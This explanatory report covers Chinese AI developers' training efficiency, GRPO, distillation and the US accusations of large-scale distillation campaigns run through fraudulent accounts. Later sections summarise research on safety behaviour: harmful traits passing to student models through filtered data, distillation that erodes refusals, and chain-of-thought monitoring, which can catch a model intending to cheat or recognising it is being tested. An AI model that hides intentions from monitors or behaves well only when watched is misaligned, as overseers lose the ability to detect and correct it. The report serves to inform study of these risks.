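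Later models store weights in even fewer bits. DeepSeek stores V4's routed experts in 4 bits, and Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits.

### Predicting more than one token

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only from predicting the next token. DeepSeek added a small module to V3 that also predicts the token after that, a technique called **multi-token prediction**. Errors in both predictions adjust the main model, so it learns more from the same text. DeepSeek suggests the technique may also encourage the model to plan ahead.

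The extra module adds some computation but produces a better model from the same data. DeepSeek found that it improved benchmark scores. Users can discard the module after training or use it to generate text faster. When used this way, the module predicts one token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while producing its next token. If the prediction is right, the model produces two tokens in little more time than it needs for one.

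### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The table also includes the R1 costs that DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, calculated at the same rental price. R1-Zero was an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone and used to help make the fine-tuning data for R1.

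| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training V3 on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Making fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
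| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The V3 report says that its total excludes earlier research and experiments with different designs and data. The total also leaves out failed runs and salaries. It includes chip rental only for the hours of the final run, but a laboratory needs chips all year. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million.

The $294,000 figure for R1 is even less useful as the price of a reasoning model, because it excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Adding the figure for V3 gives about $5.9 million.

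V3's $5.6 million can be compared with the cost of other final training runs. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1's final run would have cost about $62 million. In January 2025, some commentators compared the $5.6 million with the entire budget of OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes no sense because the figure covers only the final run.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He argued that training costs fall about fourfold each year, so V3 cost roughly what one would expect of a model released several months later. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down a cheap competitor and, unlike DeepSeek, did not publish its chip-hours. But if Amodei's figure is right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than its American rivals rather than a hundred times cheaper.

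### Group relative policy optimisation

R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Deciding which answers count as good is difficult because a score of 50% may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one.

An older method, called proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict the score the main model should expect. That second model is often as large as the first, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. **Group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, does without it. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

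advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong answers.

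If three of the four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The method therefore gives most weight to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To avoid wasting computation, developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

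GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. If the limit is a fifth in either direction, a model that gave a token a 20% chance when it wrote the answer gets no further reward for raising that chance above 24%. Another term in the formula penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

The method assigns credit crudely, giving every token in a correct answer the same advantage, including any mistakes the model made along the way. Even so, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning with this method raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

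Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of the compute. R1's 147,000 chip-hours were about 5% of V3's total, but for V3.2 DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much compute on later training as on pretraining. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single model write answers and trained that model to match the specialists' probabilities on them.

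According to codepointer, Moonshot ran 51 million small virtual computers in which K3 practised tasks as an agent. V3's training costs included nothing comparable.

### How much was new

Other researchers developed most of these ideas before DeepSeek used them. Google researchers were using mixtures of experts in language models by 2017. Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight mixture of experts, a year before V3. Mixtral used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token and matched or beat Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most of Mistral's tests. Researchers at Meta had published a version of multi-token prediction in 2024.

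DeepSeek's own contributions include latent attention, the adjustable bonuses for routing and a design with many small experts alongside shared ones. The company also says V3 was the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Much of the rest was engineering, such as adapting the training software to the H800's slow connections, though making all of this work together in one training run was also an achievement.

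Closed developers publish so little about their designs that it is hard to know how many of these techniques they were already using. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, could rely only on rumours when discussing the design of OpenAI's model. But Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, so at least one closed developer was using the most important compute-saving technique well before V3.

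Developers of open-weight models learned from one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 was dense, but Llama 4 used a mixture of experts, as *LIMINAL* (2025) describes. Z.ai's *GLM-5* uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention.

DeepSeek in turn borrowed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, to train V4. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains how Moonshot had already adapted Muon for its trillion-parameter model. Anthropic and OpenAI can read these reports too, so published methods for saving compute help the whole industry, and the developers with the most chips can use them to train even larger models.

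### What the 2026 models show

Chinese developers have used these savings to build bigger models, and their training runs have grown. The table applies the same rule of thumb to several models and covers only pretraining. The Qwen3 figures come from Alibaba's 2025 technical report.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
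| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

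Training V4 Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3, but only a quarter of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), so each training token takes more than three times as much computation as it did for K2. Moonshot also says K3's design and training were about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so the same amount of computation improved the model more. If Moonshot had trained both models on the same number of tokens, matching K3 with K2's methods would have taken roughly eight times K2's computation.

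The 2.5-fold gain is Moonshot's own estimate and includes the effect of better training data, so the new design accounts for only part of it. Efficiency did not replace scale in K3, which Moonshot made much larger as well as more efficient. The company still acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Z.ai has kept its models smaller. *GLM-5.3* has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's improvement to training after pretraining. For GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, Z.ai claims "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models". If that is right, a company could match K3's ability with a model between a quarter and just over a third of that size.

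*GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes how Z.ai further trained its existing GLM-5 base model to pass each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice. This makes 106 layer passes per token instead of 78, so the model does about 36% more layer computation without needing memory for more parameters.

Z.ai's main evidence is a test on a model with 30 billion parameters. The looped version scored higher than the ordinary one on all five benchmarks, by between 3 and 11 percentage points. It also used about 10% more training compute, however, and still scored only 30% on a school mathematics competition. The result suggests that looping helps a small model, but it is weak evidence that a model of 750 billion parameters can match one three or four times as large.

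Z.ai published no standard benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 at launch. In Z.ai's own comparison with GLM-5.3, the new model won 51% of the time, lost 23% and tied the rest, but the company did not say what the tasks were or who judged the results.

A smaller model is also not necessarily cheaper to use. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.4 easily slips into very long reasoning, though the company said this keeps improving the results (罗, 2026, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). In early outside coding tests cited by Maier, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competing model at its highest reasoning setting. A fair test of Z.ai's claim would therefore compare GLM-5.4 with K3 at the same cost per completed task.

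## What training on another model's reasoning transfers

A developer can avoid much of the cost of reinforcement learning by training its model on the outputs of a model already trained that way. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained to reason using only R1's written outputs. How much a student model gains depends on whether it is trained on the teacher model's probabilities, full reasoning traces or final answers alone, and on its existing knowledge.

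### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The classic method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). A program that recognises a photo of a BMW also gives small probabilities to wrong answers, with "garbage truck" far more likely than "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain much of what the program has learned about which things resemble each other, information that is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

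Language models do the same with the next token. The model calculates a score z for each token and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens have more influence on training. Suppose there are only three tokens, and after "The cat sat on the" the teacher's scores are 5 for "mat", 3 for "rug" and 0 for "moon". The probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6% at a temperature of 1, and 69%, 25% and 6% at a temperature of 2.

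The student then trains to minimise

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher, student) + w × H(correct token, student)

where H(p, q) = −Σ p_i × ln q_i is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when q matches p. The first term compares teacher and student at the raised temperature. The second compares the student, at a temperature of 1, with the token that actually came next. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small w. The factor T² is there because raising the temperature would otherwise weaken the first term.

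Suppose two students both give "mat", the correct token, a probability of 60% at a temperature of 2. The first gives "rug" 30% and "moon" 10%, while the second gives "rug" 10% and "moon" 30%. A loss based only on the correct token is the same for both, but the cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.79 for the first student and 1.00 for the second.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match a large network's probabilities. The large network made 67. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted a single setting, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

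This method needs the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary, and it works best if both models split text into the same tokens. Anyone can get those probabilities from an open-weight teacher, but with a closed one, outsiders usually have to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers. In the example, a single answer would usually contain "mat" and give no information about "rug". A student can recover some of the missing information from many answers, since the teacher would write "rug" about 12% of the time.

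### Letting the teacher grade the student

A student that only studies its teacher's text never sees its own mistakes. When people use it, though, it has to continue from whatever it has just written, including errors that the teacher wouldn't have made. **On-policy distillation** deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher mark it. At each position, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used this form of the loss:

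loss = average over positions of Σ_v q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the student's probability for token v and p(v) is the teacher's. The loss is zero if both models give every token the same probability, and high if the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

The most common version of on-policy distillation takes less computation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). It scores only the token the student wrote, with a reward of ln(p / q), where p is the probability the teacher gave that token and q is the probability the student gave it. If the student gave the token a 40% chance, the reward is −1.39 when the teacher gave it 10% and +0.69 when the teacher gave it 80%. The student therefore gets separate feedback on every token, whereas the reinforcement learning that produced R1 gives all the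 tokens in an answer the same credit.

DeepSeek used such a method to combine V4's specialist models into one. Outsiders generally can't use it with a closed teacher, because the service would have to return the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated.

A developer without a stronger teacher can use a second copy of the student model as the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this copy gets extra information, such as a demonstration or feedback on the student's attempt, and grades the attempt. Someone still has to supply that information, but it doesn't have to come from a rival's model.

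### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek trained R1's student models with plain fine-tuning on text and no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected about 800,000 samples covering mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks such as creative writing, then trained four Qwen models and two Llama models on them for two or three passes.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, to find out whether the teacher was necessary. The table gives percentage scores on school competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

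| Model | Source of its reasoning | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | R1's answers | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | R1's answers | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
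| Qwen, 7 billion | R1's answers | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | R1's answers | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat the self-taught version of the same model by 26 points in mathematics, 17 in programming and 7 in science. It also took much less computing power to train. The self-taught model had to generate over five million answers, 512 in each of more than 10,000 training steps.

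This comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on a base model about 20 times as large as this student. Distillation is a cheap way to bring a smaller model closer to a stronger one, but DeepSeek concluded that going further would probably still take more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

### How few examples are enough

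Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a large improvement by training a model on just 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They chose the 1,000 from the rest, covering 50 subjects and favouring questions with long traces.

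Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. That would cost $14 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers and have a wide margin of error. But scores on a 500-problem mathematics test also rose, from 84.0% to 92.6%.

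Muennighoff and colleagues found that only 53.6% of the traces led to a correct answer, so the student model can't have gained much from memorising the solutions. More likely, it had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and training on the traces led it to work for longer, check its steps and try again.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on 1,000 random examples gave far worse results than training on the selected ones, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. DeepSeek's student model of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, still scored much higher, although it also had a different teacher.

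In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such datasets and settled on one with 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's student of that size. They also found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 did better on some of the tests.

A strong teacher may skip steps that a small student needs, or use an approach the student can't carry through. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring this by giving the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it finishes. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) repairs the student's own attempts, so the corrected traces stay close to what the student can already do.

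### What transfers poorly

In 2023, researchers had good reason to doubt that imitation could transfer a model's capabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that open models trained on a closed model's answers picked up its style and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the remaining gap between the imitation models and the closed model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a powerful base model could keep its lead.

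The finding did not hold for coding and problem solving in models trained on R1's reasoning. Base models had improved a great deal by 2025, and the new models were trained on long worked solutions. But the point about base models still holds. Seven chip-hours of training could make a Qwen model good at competition mathematics only because Alibaba had already paid for its pretraining.

Factual knowledge is still hard to transfer. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME but trailed it by 16 on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. R1's samples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so the 800,000 samples contained roughly 4.3 billion tokens in total, or 0.03% of the amount of text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A model can learn how to approach a problem from a dataset of that size, but the dataset can't contain most of the teacher's factual knowledge.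 DeepSeek didn't publish its students' scores on tests of factual recall.

Students can also do badly in situations their training data didn't cover. Most of R1's samples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1's own ability in longer conversations. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested distilled models on questions about events after their training data ended, which a careful model would usually decline to answer. The distilled models declined only 8% of the time.

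Some improvement comes only when a model practices solving problems itself. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its student models, but left that work to other researchers. Even in on-policy distillation, a step that suits the teacher may leave the student with a solution it can't complete. The method in *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore gives more weight to the teacher's choices that raise the student's chance of success.

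A company with a good base model can therefore quickly get close to a rival's performance in mathematics and coding by training on the rival's reasoning traces. It will probably also need a lot of reinforcement learning to surpass the rival, or to match it on long agent tasks where the model has to recover from its own errors.

### Whether refusals carry over

Reasoning transfers much more reliably than safety behaviour. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 was less safe in every test than the original model it was built on.

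R1's own safety training was weaker than that of the best closed models, which could be part of the explanation. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks could also make students less likely to refuse harmful requests, across several model families. The training made students better at following instructions, and they then followed harmful ones more often. Those experiments trained only small add-ons to the models, so the size of the effect in full training is uncertain.

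Copying a teacher's refusals doesn't necessarily make a student model safer either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after training on the safe responses that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to harmful requests in several languages. The paper suggests that the students saw the refusals but not the reasoning that led to them, and may have forgotten some of their earlier safety training.

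*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found a similar shallowness in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Whether it refused depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning, whereas in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the decision developed gradually over the whole trace. The two models differ in many other ways, so distillation may not be the cause. If it is, the student has learned to imitate the wording of deliberation, but most of what it writes has little effect on whether it refuses.

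Distillation can improve some safety behaviours and worsen others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, distilled models leaked private information in 5% of cases in one test, compared with 22% for ordinary models, but agreed with stereotypes about twice as often. A developer that distils a model has to test its safety again, and probably redo some of the safety training, whatever teacher model it used.

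### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often filter a teacher model's outputs before training another model on them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering may not stop the teacher's traits from passing to the other model. Fuller results appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). The researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. When asked, the copy gave "owl" as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

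Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it behave badly in general, then had it write number sequences. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions. In another test, the teacher wrote reasoning traces for school mathematics, and the researchers kept only correct traces with no sign of bad behaviour. A student trained on these gave harmful or hostile answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

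The numbers don't seem to contain a message that a model can read. Putting the same sequences in a model's prompt, without training the model on them, had no effect on its preferences.

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step can have this effect in any neural network, provided teacher and student start from the same weights. The idea is easiest to see when the student minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights change by a small amount d. On any given text, its outputs then change by about J × d, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match those outputs takes a first step proportional to Jᵀ × J × d. To check whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

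d · (Jᵀ J d) = |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and almost always moves at least slightly towards it. This is true whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

In most of their experiments, traits didn't pass between different base models. Later work found that they sometimes do, though much more weakly. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small models and counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students did so, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different designs, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that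 after training on a million sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

Abilities can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to as much as 60% after it trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student gained nothing from such answers, though it learned the task easily from direct examples.

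Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The researchers found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in only 13% without them.

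Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it doesn't occur only with LoRA. But their model had only 160 million parameters, and Nief and colleagues used models at least 25 times as large. The effect is real but fragile, and nobody has shown how often it matters in the training of a leading model.

A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's or GPT's answers is unlikely to transfer many traits this way, although ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families better than numbers do. The risk is greater when a company trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier version, or when someone fine-tunes one Qwen model on another's answers. Open weights make the second case common because many models share the same few bases. To judge this risk, developers would have to know which base model a teacher came from, as well as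 what its data looks like.

### What hiding the traces costs

Developers of closed models show summaries instead of the models' full reasoning, partly to make copying harder. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher's full traces to operate websites completed 41.5% of tasks, compared with 33.6% when the reasoning was removed from the traces. Cutting the reasoning off partway seemed to be worse than removing it, perhaps because the student learned to stop partway through its own reasoning.

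The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher with a larger thinking budget, and the student's score fell to 24.4%. They suspect that more of this teacher's reasoning was hidden and that the visible text was only a condensed version.

Providers can also reword traces instead of hiding them. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed the model's remarks to itself and reordered its intermediate conclusions, which left the content readable for people. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the altered traces scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, down from 54.2%. The student still learned a good deal, so rewording slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Hiding the traces doesn't prevent it either, because students can still learn from the answers. *TraceForge* (2026) explores whether adding artificial reasoning to those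 answers makes them better training data.

Hidden traces also make closed models harder to check. A trace can reveal that a model intends to cheat on a task even when its actions look normal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. For comparison, OpenAI used other companies' models that expose their full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model distilled from R1.

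*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's monitoring results without the reasoning traces. It accepts that developers have legitimate reasons for keeping traces from the public, but argues that qualified third parties should have access. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* goes further and calls for access to the model's internals, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave well without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

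Giving a few evaluators private access to a model's reasoning would preserve most of the protection against copying, since a distiller needs thousands of traces and a way to train on them. But the developer still sets the terms of access. When METR tested GPT-5 with special access to its reasoning, OpenAI asked that only its own models be used to monitor those transcripts, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

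## How much Chinese developers took from American models

American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns, in which a company collects a closed model's outputs on a large scale, against the owner's terms, to train a rival model. There is strong evidence that several Chinese companies did this, but it is much harder to tell how much their models gained.

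### The accusations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In a memo that TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* dates to 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

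Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and an answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers and accounts opened under false identities.

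In a 23 April memo known as NSTM-4, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. That summer he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

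The fullest government account is advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 8 September. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Chinese start-up StepFun had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

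Anthropic also published much larger counts that month. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which its February figures did not include. DeepSeek's count was 12.1 million in 14 days, about 80 times its total in the February figures.

### How good the evidence is

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

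Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but other evidence also suggests that Chinese developers took from American models. Eight researchers from seven institutions found signs that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models, and their paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. Some Chinese researchers openly describe using American models' outputs. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found that paper among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents it reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

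Release dates weaken parts of the government's case. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to help train V3 and R1. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after January 2025, when both DeepSeek models were already public. They could have helped only with later versions, such as R1-0528 or V3.2. The listed models that were available in time for the original R1 were mostly older variants of GPT-4, which were not reasoning models.

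Even if the accusation about Fable 5 is true, Fable's outputs could have influenced only the last stage of Kimi K3's training, because Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Fable 5's public release. Moonshot could have collected data from older Claude models for much longer.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But such data is cheap to buy. At $10 per million tokens, roughly OpenAI's price for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, less than 2% of DeepSeek's figure. If distillation did matter to V3, the main omission is what OpenAI and others spent developing the teacher models.

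### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A year earlier, DeepSeek had told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but it accepted that the web pages in its pretraining data would have included some AI-written text.

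Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

The agencies said that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but does not tell companies to use American models.

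### Ordinary practice and commercial interests

Distillation is common and generally legal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that American developers founded, counts it as authorised when a company distils its own model or one whose licence allows it. Nvidia, for example, has distilled DeepSeek's models under such a licence. The dispute is therefore about distilling models in breach of a service's terms, using false accounts.

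Some critics see the complaint as hypocritical. CyberScoop notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies who say the developers trained on their work illegally. That affects how much sympathy the developers deserve, but not how much Chinese models gained.

The accusers have a stake in how much distillation explains. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and supports export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as evidence that the controls don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The case for export controls looks stronger if distillation explains more of that progress. Chinese developers have the opposite incentive, since they want credit for their engineering.

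Reuters' sources disagree in the same way. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### A rough estimate of the volume

The amount of text involved is roughly

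tokens collected ≈ exchanges × tokens per exchange

The table assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange, close to the average length of the samples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models distilled from R1. It compares the resulting token total with the pretraining data of a model from the same developer. The exchange counts come from Anthropic and are all lower bounds.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share |
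|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 14.8 trillion (V3) | 0.005% |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 15.5 trillion (Kimi K2) | 0.1% |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 65 billion | – | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 0.4 million | 2 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion | 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 2% |
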